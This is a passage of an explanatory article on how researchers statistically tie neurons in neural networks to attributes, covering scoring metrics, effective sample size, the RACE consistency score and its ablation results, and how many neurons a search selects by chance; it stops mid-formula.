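# How many inputs it takes to tie a neuron to an attribute, and how consistency across inputs is measured

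## What it means to say that a neuron tracks an attribute

An artificial neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, for every input. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, sometimes find a neuron whose activation is high on one kind of input and low on the rest. They say that such a neuron tracks that kind of input. They have reported neurons for French text, for emotions, and for questions that a language model answers with made-up facts.

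Each such report rests on a limited sample of inputs, because nobody can run a network on every possible sentence. Researchers record the activations on that sample and keep the neurons that match best. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) give a hypothetical example of how a sample can mislead. A model reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, and one of its neurons seems to track clouding of the lung but actually responds to markings particular to one hospital. If every image comes from that hospital, adding more of them will not expose the mistake. A neuron can also match an attribute by chance, and more images do make that less likely.

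### Ten sentences and three neurons

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any network component. By this definition, one layer of BERT base, an early language model, has 768 neurons. Researchers often treat a weighted sum of neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into parts that are easier to read) in the same way. Each gives one number per input, so the same calculations apply.

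An attribute is the property that the neuron supposedly tracks. It can belong to the input, such as being in French, or to the model's behaviour on the input, such as getting the answer wrong. The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which researchers record activations, each labelled by whether it has the attribute.

An invented probing dataset contains ten sentences and the activations of three neurons, on a scale from 0 to 10. The attribute is "French". Four of the ten sentences have it, so the base rate (the share of inputs with the attribute) is 0.4.

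| Sentence | Language | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Le train est en retard. | French | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2. Elle habite à Lyon. | French | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 3. Où est la gare ? | French | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 4. Il pleut. | French | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5. El tren llega tarde. | Spanish | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 6. Vive en Sevilla. | Spanish | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 7. Il treno è partito. | Italian | 1 | 6 | 0 |
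| 8. The train is late. | English | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. She lives in Leeds. | English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. It is raining. | English | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A score measures how well a neuron matches the attribute on these inputs. Four common scores count a neuron as either firing or not firing on each input, so someone has to choose an activation threshold. If a neuron fires when its activation is 5 or more, neuron A fires on sentences 1, 2 and 3.

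Accuracy is the share of inputs on which firing and the attribute agree. For neuron A they disagree only on sentence 4, so its accuracy is 0.9. Precision is the share of inputs with the attribute among those that make the neuron fire, which for neuron A is three out of three, or 1.0. Recall is the share of inputs with the attribute that make the neuron fire, which is three out of four, or 0.75. IoU, short for intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both have the attribute and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For neuron A this is also three out of four, or 0.75.

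The other two scores use the raw activations, without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input with the attribute has a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and neuron A orders 23 of them correctly (sentence 4 has a lower activation than sentence 5), so its AUROC is 0.96. Correlation measures how closely the activations rise and fall with a label of 1 for French and 0 for everything else, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 0.83 for neuron A.

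| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | IoU | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Neuron B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Neuron C | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Neurons B and C have the same accuracy, but B fires on every sentence in a Romance language, while C fires only on the one question. According to Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, high recall with low precision suggests that a neuron tracks something broader than the attribute, or several unrelated things at once, while high precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower.

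*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the meanings of precision and recall, because it treats the neuron's firing as the truth and the attribute as the prediction. Anyone comparing these numbers across papers has to check which definitions each paper uses.

Accuracy is worse, because a neuron that never fires would score 0.6 on the ten sentences, six of which are not French, and 0.999 if only one input in a thousand had the attribute. AUROC can also be misleadingly high, though less obviously. Suppose that 10 inputs in 10,000 have the attribute, and that a neuron's activation on each of the 10 is higher than on 99% of the others. Its AUROC is 0.99, but about 100 inputs without the attribute activate it more strongly than any of the 10 do. Any threshold low enough to catch all 10 therefore gives a precision of at most about 10 in 110, or 9%.

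Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this kind of insensitivity. They paired a neuron with its correct attribute, then either deleted half of the attribute's labels at random or doubled them by labelling random extra inputs, and checked whether the score fell as it should. Correlation and IoU passed both tests. Accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC each failed at least one, in whichever direction they are computed, mainly because they handle rare attributes poorly. The tests concern how well a description fits a given neuron, which is only one of the two things researchers use these scores for.

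### Two searches with one name

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attribute neuron B tracks. Among the candidates "French", "English" and "question", "French" has the highest IoU, at 0.57. If "Romance language" is added to the candidates, it scores highest, with a perfect 1.0. If the researcher instead asks which neuron tracks "French", the answer is neuron A, with an IoU of 0.75.

Both searches go by the name of neuron identification. Yan and colleagues use it for the search that fixes a neuron *f* and picks the attribute *c* with the highest score from a list *C*, on a probing dataset *D*:

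best attribute for *f* = the *c* in *C* that maximises score(*f*, *c*; *D*)

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, use it for the reverse, which fixes the attribute and looks through the set *N* of all the neurons:

best neuron for *c* = the *f* in *N* that maximises score(*f*, *c*; *D*)

Sajjad and colleagues call these two questions "concept search" and "neuron search". Answering one does not answer the other. For example, French was the best of three labels for neuron B, but B is not the best neuron for French. Either search also returns a best match even when no good match exists. Neuron C would count as a question neuron, with an IoU of 1.0, based on a single sentence.

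The sets of candidates also differ in size. Yan and colleagues simulated the search for an attribute with a list of 1,000 candidates. Cavus and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity predicts that a model will answer a question wrongly. They searched all 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B (34 layers of 10,240), and their method kept 9, 8 and 4 of them on three sets of questions. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one is selected by chance, and the more inputs researchers need before they can trust all the scores at once.

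There are many ways to search for neurons, and *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) covers six, each of which ranks all the neurons for a given attribute. Some methods score every neuron separately, as in the table above. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from many activations together, and keep the neurons to which the probe gives the most weight. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to at most *k* neurons, and with *k* = 1 the probe is a threshold on a single neuron. With larger *k*, neurons are selected for what they add to the others, so a neuron with an excellent score of its own can be left out if a near-copy is already included.

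### What counts as one input

In the example an input was a sentence. For an image model it is usually an image, although some studies score a neuron pixel by pixel. Deciding what counts as an input is harder for language models, because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at every token. To get one number for a sentence, researchers have to take the average, the maximum, or the value at a chosen position. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging cannot separate a neuron for French nouns from a neuron for French verbs. Scoring each token separately avoids that problem and produces a much larger sample, since a hundred prompts of 200 tokens become 20,000 observations.

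The 20,000 tokens are not independent observations, because tokens in one prompt share a topic, a language, an author and a style, and a neuron that is active at one token tends to be active at the next. Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

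Statisticians correct for it with an effective sample size. Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, give the formula for *n* animals with *m* heart cells from each:

effective sample size = *n* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between animals. It is 0 when cells from the same animal are no more alike than cells from different animals, and 1 when cells from the same animal are identical. With an ICC of 0.5, 200 cells from ten animals (20 each) give about as much information as 19 independent cells.

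The same calculation applies when prompts replace animals and tokens replace cells. With an ICC of 0.5, the 100 prompts of 200 tokens are equivalent to 199 independent observations. With an ICC of 0.1 they are equivalent to 957, and with 0.01 to about 6,700. Longer prompts soon stop helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by the ICC. At an ICC of 0.1, that limit is 1,000 observations for 100 prompts of any length.

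The ICC of a given neuron has to be measured on the data at hand, but activations are correlated over long stretches of text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the 500 preceding tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of a layer's activations at a token. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured five language models and found that correlations extend further in deeper layers. When they shuffled the token positions within each text, a component of the correlation common to the whole sequence remained, which is the closest thing in their results to an ICC. Both papers describe whole layers, but single neurons may well differ.

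The effect of clustering also depends on the kind of attribute. If the attribute belongs to the whole prompt, as a language does, all 200 tokens in a prompt have the same label, which varies only between prompts. If it changes from token to token, as being a verb does, tokens with and without the attribute can be compared within each prompt, and clustering usually reduces the effective sample size less.

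Papers differ in what they count as one observation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score how consistently neurons contribute on code and on mathematics, and they count each pair of a prompt and a token position as one observation. That gives them 98,560 observations on one set of programming tasks and 705,426 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Their statistical model treats these observations as independent, so its uncertainty estimate for each neuron is almost certainly too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is stricter, and computes every statistic within a cluster of related prompts before comparing clusters. For one of its measurements, treating rows as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

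The correction can be large even for whole responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The ICC by prompt was 0.171, which reduces the effective sample to about 1,716, so the published error margins were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The prompts themselves are not always independent either, because test sets often grow out of a few templates and their paraphrases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula with the template family as the cluster.

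### Why two studies find different neurons

Two teams can look for neurons that track the same attribute in the same model and come back with different lists, partly because they sampled different inputs. If the ten sentences had included a longer French sentence in place of "Il pleut", neuron A might have fired on all four French sentences and scored an IoU of 1.0 instead of 0.75. With 4,000 French sentences, replacing one would barely change the score. As the probing dataset grows, each neuron's score approaches the value it would have on the whole source of inputs, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent inputs. The ranking of the neurons stabilises too, though two neurons with nearly equal scores may keep switching order until the dataset is very large.

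The kind of input also matters, and adding more inputs of the same kind may not help. If the Spanish and Italian sentences are replaced with English ones, neuron B has an IoU of 1.0 for French, against 0.75 for neuron A. With ten thousand French and English sentences, neuron B would still wrongly come out ahead, and we would be more confident in the result. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar example with politicians. If the inputs without the attribute are random tokens, a neuron for politicians looks the same as a neuron for people in general. If those inputs are only the names of other people, it looks the same as a neuron for anything political.

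The comparison between neurons also depends on the method. Neuron B has higher recall than neuron C, but C has higher precision and a slightly higher correlation (0.41 to 0.38). Repeating the ten sentences a thousand times would not change any of these numbers.

Cavus and colleagues measured all three effects in one study. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons that two sets share by the number found in either, so identical sets score 1 and sets with no overlap score 0. When they redrew the inputs from the same set of questions, the index averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the question set. Between different question sets, it ranged from 0 to 0.29. They also changed the penalty that keeps the probe's weights small from L1, which gives weight to only a few neurons, to L2, which spreads weight over many. At most a quarter of the original neurons stayed on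 a list of the same length. The study covered one model and one attribute, with five redraws and sets of ten neurons or fewer. In sets that small, changing one neuron moves the index a good deal. For example, two sets of four that share three neurons score only 0.6.

Cavus and colleagues treat disagreement between penalties as a warning that neurons other than the chosen ones would also serve. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion in a model that handles both images and text, by contrast describes the disagreement between its methods for picking emotion-sensitive neurons as "informative rather than a defect", because each method captures a different sense of the term. That defence works where the methods were meant to measure different things. It is weaker for two penalties on the same probe, because changing the penalty isn't meant to change the attribute.

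## Scoring how consistently one neuron responds

A neuron can have a high average activation on French sentences because nearly all of them activate it moderately, or because a few activate it very strongly. Researchers looking for a French neuron usually want a consistent one, whose response stays much the same across different French sentences, so they can't identify it from the average alone.

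In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) treats a neuron's response to a concept as a distribution of values, one per prompt, with a mean and a spread. Any single score leaves out part of that distribution.

### Two neurons with the same average

Suppose 100 inputs share an attribute. A steady neuron gives about 0.5 on each, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of values from their mean) of 0.1. A bursty neuron gives 10 on five of the inputs and 0 on the other 95. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the bursty neuron's standard deviation is 2.19.

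Switching off the steady neuron has a small effect for every input, while switching off the bursty neuron has a large effect for five inputs and none for the rest. The bursty neuron may also track something narrower than the attribute, as neuron C did with questions. Its mean is less certain too, and would be 0.2 if the sample had happened to include only two of the inputs that activate it.

A researcher can allow for that uncertainty by ranking neurons on a lower bound for the mean. The bound uses the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates the difference between the two with the blood sugar of 36 people. The standard deviation of 30 mg/dL describes how much people differ from one another. The standard error, 30/√36 = 5 mg/dL, describes how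 precisely the 36 measurements estimate the population average.

lower bound = mean − *t* × standard deviation / √*n*

For a one-sided 95% bound with 100 inputs, *t* is 1.66. The steady neuron gets 0.5 − 1.66 × 0.01 = 0.48, and the bursty neuron gets 0.5 − 1.66 × 0.219 = 0.14.

### How RACE builds its score

RACE (Residual Alignment for Consistency Estimation), from Wang and colleagues, ranks neurons by this kind of bound. It avoids raw activations because a neuron can activate strongly and still have little effect on the network.

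A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, carries a vector for each token from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (or feed-forward) module, which processes each token separately. Both add an update to the stream. The MLP's update is a sum over its neurons, in which each neuron's activation *a* multiplies a fixed output vector *w*:

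update = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

RACE measures how far each neuron's share of the sum points in the same direction as the total:

*d* = update / length of the update

*e* = *a* × (*w* · *d*)

Suppose a module has three neurons, which add (3, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0). The total is (4, 0), so *d* is (1, 0), and the contributions *e* are 3, 2 and −1. The contributions of any module's neurons sum to the length of its update, which is 4 here. The second coordinates, 2 and −2, cancel out, so they don't affect the contributions. The third contribution is negative because that neuron points against the total. For attention modules, Wang and colleagues treat each output channel as a neuron and apply the same formula.

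They considered projecting onto the direction of the model's final answer instead, but rejected this because later layers can erase what earlier ones add, and because such a score would favour neurons near the end of the network. A high contribution therefore means that a neuron matters to its own module's output, and only an intervention can show whether it matters to the answer.

RACE records *e* at every token of the model's answers, which gives *n* values per neuron. It then assumes that these values follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance, and starts from a prior, a guess about both that the data then revise. The prior is a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which makes the revision exact and cheap to compute. It has four settings, with the defaults μ₀ = 0 and λ₀ = α₀ = β₀ = 1, and amounts to little more than one imaginary observation of 0. If the *n* values have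 mean *ē* and their squared distances from *ē* sum to *SS*, the revised settings are:

λₙ = λ₀ + *n*

αₙ = α₀ + *n*/2

μₙ = (λ₀μ₀ + *nē*) / λₙ

βₙ = β₀ + *SS*/2 + λ₀*n*(*ē* − μ₀)² / (2λₙ)

The revised distribution for the neuron's true mean (its posterior) is Student's *t* distribution centred on μₙ, with 2αₙ degrees of freedom and a scale *s* that plays the part of the standard error:

*s* = √(βₙ / (αₙλₙ))

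score = μₙ − *t* × *s*, or 0 if that is negative

Here *t* is the 95th percentile of the standard *t* distribution with 2αₙ degrees of freedom. If the model is right, the neuron's true mean is above the score with 95% probability, so the score is a lower credible bound.

With 100 inputs, the steady neuron has *SS* = 0.99, so βₙ = 1.62, *s* = 0.018 and the score is 0.47. The bursty neuron has *SS* = 475, so βₙ = 238.6, *s* = 0.215 and the score is 0.14. These scores are almost the same as the simple bounds, with the prior lowering the steady neuron's score by about 0.01. The prior matters more for weak neurons. With 100 observations and the default settings, *s* is always at least 0.014, so any neuron with a mean below about 0.023 scores 0, however steady it is.

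Scores tend to be higher in later layers, so Wang and colleagues rank neurons within each layer and module, and select the same number from each layer.

### The bound rises as inputs are added

Suppose the researcher collects 10,000 inputs, of which 500 give 10 on the bursty neuron and 9,500 give 0. The neuron behaves as before, but its standard error is ten times smaller, so its bound rises from 0.14 to 0.46. The steady neuron's bound rises from 0.48 to 0.50. With even more inputs, both bounds approach 0.5 and the scores no longer separate the two neurons.

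So the bound measures how certain the mean is, not how evenly the neuron responds. Wang and colleagues define consistency as a large mean contribution with a small variance across observations. Their model estimates the variance as βₙ/(αₙ − 1), which is about 4.8 for the bursty neuron at either sample size, but the score uses it only after dividing it by roughly *n*.

RACE's samples are so large that a neuron with the bursty pattern would score close to its mean. With the 98,560 observations from the programming problems, it would score 0.49, 2% below its mean, and with the 705,426 from the mathematics problems, it would score less than 1% below. The 98,560 observations come from 378 answers. Even if tokens in the same answer had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, which would make those observations worth about 3,650 independent ones, the score would be 0.44, still close to the mean.

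Subtracting standard deviations instead of standard errors would distinguish the two neurons. A bound of the mean minus 1.66 standard deviations is about 0.33 for the steady neuron and below zero for the bursty one, however many inputs there are. This test is strict, because a neuron fails if its standard deviation exceeds 60% of its mean.

### Other scores for the same two neurons

| | Steady, 100 inputs | Bursty, 100 inputs | Steady, 10,000 inputs | Bursty, 10,000 inputs |
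|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower bound on the mean | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Share of inputs above 0 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Mean / standard deviation | 5.0 | 0.23 | 5.0 | 0.23 |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The share of inputs on which a neuron fires separates the two neurons at any sample size, but it doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 on every input also gets 100%. The share also depends on the threshold for firing. If firing means an activation above 1, the steady neuron gets 0% and the bursty neuron still gets 5%.

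Counting activations above zero also misses neurons whose activation goes down in response to an attribute. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares each neuron's whole distribution of activations in one language with its distribution in another, and selects neurons whose two distributions hardly overlap. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it found had a negative average activation on English text.

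The count can also fail because of where researchers measure the activation. In many current models, an MLP neuron computes a gate value and multiplies it by a second number. The study found that the gate is positive on about 25% of tokens, with a roughly threefold difference between the most and least active languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so the share of positive values barely distinguishes languages. The study measured selectivity as the harm that overwriting the selected neurons does to the target language, divided by the harm it does to other languages. Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate reduced selectivity by 74–90% for two methods based on counting and by 29–37% for the overlap method. RACE uses the product, so a simple count would be a poor substitute for its score.

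Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives 5.0 for the steady neuron and 0.23 for the bursty one, and adding inputs does not change these ratios. But the ratio does not reflect how large the responses are. A neuron that always gives about 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, has a ratio of 10, twice the steady neuron's, although its response is 500 times smaller.

Wilam divides by a different spread, the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary input. The study measured responses to Python elements, such as the for loop, in a code model called OpenCoder-1.5B. A value of 2 means that the neuron's average response to a for loop exceeds its average response to the same word outside a loop by two of its ordinary standard deviations. This puts neurons on one scale, but the numerator is still a difference of means, so a steady neuron and a bursty one get the same value if their mean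 differences and ordinary spreads match. The unit can also change during training. The ordinary spread shrank as the model trained, so the overall response in these units grew for 144 of 169 Python elements, while the raw response shrank for 148.

Another common score, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the mean on inputs with the attribute and the mean on inputs without it, divided by their pooled standard deviation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses it alongside a plain difference of means to find neurons that respond to harmful requests, since a single extreme input can produce a large difference. But it selects every neuron that passes either test, so a single extreme input can still get a neuron selected. Filtering by *d* can also keep a large share of neurons. In *DPN-LE* (2026), a search for neurons related to personality traits, 40.5% of the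 neurons in one layer of a LLaMA model had an absolute *d* above 0.8 for openness, and 50.1% in one layer of a Qwen model.

Researchers sometimes report a significance test alongside *d*, but adding inputs affects the two differently. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looks for neurons that separate original literary prose from AI-written prose, computes both *d* and Welch's *t*, which divides the difference of means by its standard error. If the bursty neuron stays at 0 on the comparison texts, its *d* is 0.32 with either 100 or 10,000 inputs per group, but its *t* rises from 2.3 to 23. Under the study's significance threshold of about 10⁻⁸, which corrects for testing 98,304 neurons, the neuron would fail with 100 inputs per group and pass with 10,000. The study avoids this dependence on sample size by ranking neurons by *d*.

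Neuroscientists have a score designed for evenness, called lifetime sparseness. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* gives the formula, for a neuron with response *r* to each of *n* stimuli:

sparseness = (1 − (mean of *r*)² / mean of *r*²) / (1 − 1/*n*)

The sparseness score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single stimulus. Like the ratio of mean to standard deviation, it does not depend on the overall scale of the responses. It is meant for responses that are never negative, such as firing rates in a brain. A language model neuron that alternates between +1 and −1 has a mean of 0, so it would count as extremely sparse even though it responds to every input.

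The size and evenness of a neuron's responses are separate properties, so reporting both the mean and the standard deviation is safer than combining them into one score.

### What happened when researchers switched the neurons off

To find out whether high-scoring neurons matter, Wang and colleagues set their activations to zero and measured how much worse the model did. They scored neurons on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python problems, or on MATH-500. They then tested the model on the same set, on a second set from the same domain (HumanEval+ for code, AMC for mathematics), and on benchmarks outside the domain. Their index of specificity compares the average relative drop in accuracy inside the domain with the drop outside it:

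index = ln(drop inside / (drop outside + 0.01)), or 0 if that is negative

An index of 2.9 means that the drop inside the domain was about 18 times the sum of the drop outside it and 0.01. The table compares RACE with the plain mean of the same contributions, their mean divided by their standard deviation, and the better of two gradient methods, which estimate a neuron's importance by working backwards from the model's answer. "Unfiltered" means the top five neurons in each layer, and "filtered" means the top 1% after removing neurons that also rank highly on general text.

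| Model and task | Modules | RACE | Plain mean | Mean / SD | Better gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code, unfiltered | MLP | 2.91 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, unfiltered | MLP | 2.93 | 2.47 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, code, filtered | MLP | 2.65 | 2.26 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, filtered | MLP | 1.76 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 1.46 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, maths, filtered | MLP | 1.65 | 1.35 | 0.00 | not tested |
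| Qwen3-4B, code, unfiltered | Attention | 1.62 | 1.37 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, unfiltered | Attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, code, filtered | Attention | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, filtered | Attention | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, maths, filtered | Attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |

RACE did best on MLP neurons in every row. On the larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, suppressing RACE's top 1% of MLP neurons cut accuracy from about 86% to 57% on MATH-500 and from 80% to 14% on AMC. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, which measures general knowledge, fell only from 84.7% to 82.7%, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, fell from 48.6% to 39.8%.

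The margin over the plain mean is small. In the first row, suppressing either list reduced HumanEval+ to 0% and left MBPP+ at 74–75%. The gap between 2.91 and 2.79 comes almost entirely from the benchmarks outside the domain, and two more wrong answers on AMC's 134 questions would close it.

The gaps in the other MLP rows are wider and always favour RACE, but the uncertainty penalty probably explains little of them. As Wang and colleagues point out, the posterior mean ranks neurons in the same order as the plain mean, so only the penalty can change the ranking. With 705,426 observations, the penalty lowers even the bursty neuron's score by less than 1%, so the two rankings should be nearly identical. The gaps could come from a few neurons near the cutoff, or from chance, because the model samples its answers at random and each figure is an average of only three runs.

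RACE's advantage over the gradient methods seems to come mostly from measuring contributions to the module's output, since the plain mean of those contributions also beat those methods in three of the four MLP rows where both were tested. Measuring the contributions adds about 0.6 times the compute needed to run the model, while the gradient methods add about 144 times.

Some methods scored higher than RACE on attention neurons. On code without filtering, the gradient method AttnLRP scored 2.00 against RACE's 1.62, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation also scored higher than RACE. On mathematics with filtering, averaging the raw activations scored 1.28 against RACE's 0.32.

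The ratio did worst on MLP neurons, with an index of 0.00 in every MLP row of the table. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neurons with weak activity that varies little, which get a high ratio for the reason given above. Removing the neurons it selected in OLMo-3.1-32B also lowered the MMLU-Redux score to 52.8%. RACE's prior keeps *s* above zero, which prevents the same failure at small sample sizes.

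A further test suggests that a consistent neuron may not have to point the same way as its module. By design, RACE gives a score of 0 to neurons with reliably negative contributions. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how reliably negative they were and suppressed the top five MLP neurons per layer for mathematics. The index was 2.31, and MATH-500 accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, compared with 64% when they used RACE's own selection.

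### Filtering out neurons that respond to everything

A neuron that contributes consistently on code may contribute just as consistently on everything else. When Wang and colleagues suppressed ten or more unfiltered neurons per layer, the model's output broke down in general. Even suppressing five MLP neurons per layer selected for code raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The neurons chosen for code therefore mattered more to ordinary English than to code. The index of 2.91 for this same selection does not reflect this damage because every benchmark it uses consists of problems or questions.

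The filter first scores neurons on a reference corpus, WikiText-2 by default. It then removes the neurons that rank highest there from the ranking for code, and moves down the list until it has enough neurons. After filtering, suppressing the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer raised perplexity by 77% on MBPP+, 24% on MATH-500 and 3% on WikiText-2. The WikiText-2 increase is small partly because the filter used the same corpus, so the accuracy tests are better evidence of how selective the suppression is. MBPP+ fell from 82.3% to 3.2% and HumanEval+ from 83.5% to 1.2%, while MATH-500 fell from 94.4% to 85.4% and MMLU-Redux rose by a point. Replacing WikiText-2 with 10,000 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, changed none of the six accuracies by more than about 3 points.

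Filtering works less well on attention neurons than on MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons for code, mathematics and general text. Of the attention neurons on at least one of the three lists, 26% were on all three, compared with 8.5% of the MLP neurons. Removing the shared neurons leaves a weaker signal, which may explain the low attention scores in the table.

The method can also isolate a much narrower attribute. Wang and colleagues scored neurons on 1,000 Python statements that contain a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. Suppressing ten filtered neurons per layer cut the number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension from 55 to 16, while suppressing the same number of neurons selected for code in general cut it only to 44.

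### Scoring only the first token

By default, RACE records contributions at every token the model generates. Wang and colleagues also tried recording them only at the first generated token of each answer, then suppressed the top 1% of filtered MLP neurons as before. MBPP+ accuracy fell from 82.3% to 70.4%, compared with a fall to 3.2% when they scored all the tokens. HumanEval+ accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.8%, compared with a fall to 1.2%.

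They conclude that the number of observations is critical, and their other results support the view that more data helps (with 100 of the 378 problems, the top 1% of MLP neurons had a Jaccard index of 0.82 with the full-data selection). But the ablation both cuts the observations from 98,560 to 378 and restricts them to a position where the model has not yet written any code. Answers to programming problems often open with the same few words or the same formatting mark, so neurons that contribute consistently there may have more to do with starting an answer than with programming. Scoring 378 tokens drawn at random from the whole answers would separate the effect of having fewer observations from the effect of their position.

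## How neurons get selected by chance when examples are few

Given the number of neurons and the number of inputs, we can calculate how many unrelated neurons a search will select by chance.

### Perfect scores by luck

Suppose a researcher records activations on 20 inputs, 10 with the attribute and 10 without. A neuron separates the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.0) if its ten highest activations are all on inputs with the attribute. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs out of 20. If the neuron is unrelated to the attribute, each set is equally likely to have the highest activations, so the probability of perfect separation is 1 in 184,756.

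If none of the 348,160 neurons that Cavus and colleagues searched were related to the attribute, an average of 348,160 / 184,756 ≈ 1.9 neurons would still separate the groups perfectly by chance.

Good but imperfect scores are much more common. An AUROC of at least 0.9 allows up to 10 of the 100 pairs to be in the wrong order, and 139 of the 184,756 outcomes reach that score. About 262 unrelated neurons would therefore reach it.

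| Inputs with / without the attribute | Possible outcomes | Unrelated neurons with perfect separation | Unrelated neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 252 | about 1,380 | about 5,530 |
| 10 / 10 | 184,756 | 1.9 | 262 |
| 20 / 20 | 138 billion | 0.000003 | 0.5 |

These numbers double if the researcher also accepts neurons whose activation is lower on inputs with the attribute.

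Using many inputs doesn't help much if very few of them have the attribute. If three of 100 inputs have it, there are 161,700 possible sets of three inputs that could have the highest activations, and on average 2.2 unrelated neurons would separate the groups perfectly. Only one of the ten sentences in the earlier example was a question, so one in ten unrelated neurons would activate most on it, as neuron C did.

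The calculation assumes that no two inputs give a neuron the same activation. Ties can only reduce the number of perfect neurons. For example, a neuron that gives 0 on 15 of the 20 inputs can't separate the two groups of ten. The calculation also assumes that the labels are unrelated to the activations, so every way of assigning them to the inputs is equally likely.

Tokens from the same prompt violate that second assumption. Suppose the ten tokens with the attribute come from two prompts, the other ten come from two more, and each neuron's activation barely changes within a prompt. There are then only six possibilities for which two prompts activate a neuron most strongly, so about 58,000 unrelated neurons would separate the two groups of tokens perfectly by chance.

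The expected number of perfect unrelated neurons is the sum of 348,160 separate probabilities, so it stays at 1.9 however strongly the neurons are correlated. Correlation does change how these neurons are distributed across samples. If all neurons were independent, about 85% of samples with 10 inputs in each group would contain at least one perfect unrelated neuron. If the neurons came in groups of ten exact copies, only about 17% of samples would, but each of those samples would contain at least ten. Ten perfect neurons might therefore look like ten pieces of evidence when they all result from the same coincidence.

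### Why the best score is too high

Searching for the highest score favours neurons that happened to do well on the sample, so the winner's score is usually higher than it would be on new inputs. The effect is easiest to calculate for correlation. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables over *n* observations. Its square follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*n* − 2)/2. The same distribution applies when one of the variables is a yes-or-no label, and it leads to a simple recipe for the typical (median) highest correlation among *N* independent, unrelated neurons:

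*t* = the value that Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 0.69/*N*

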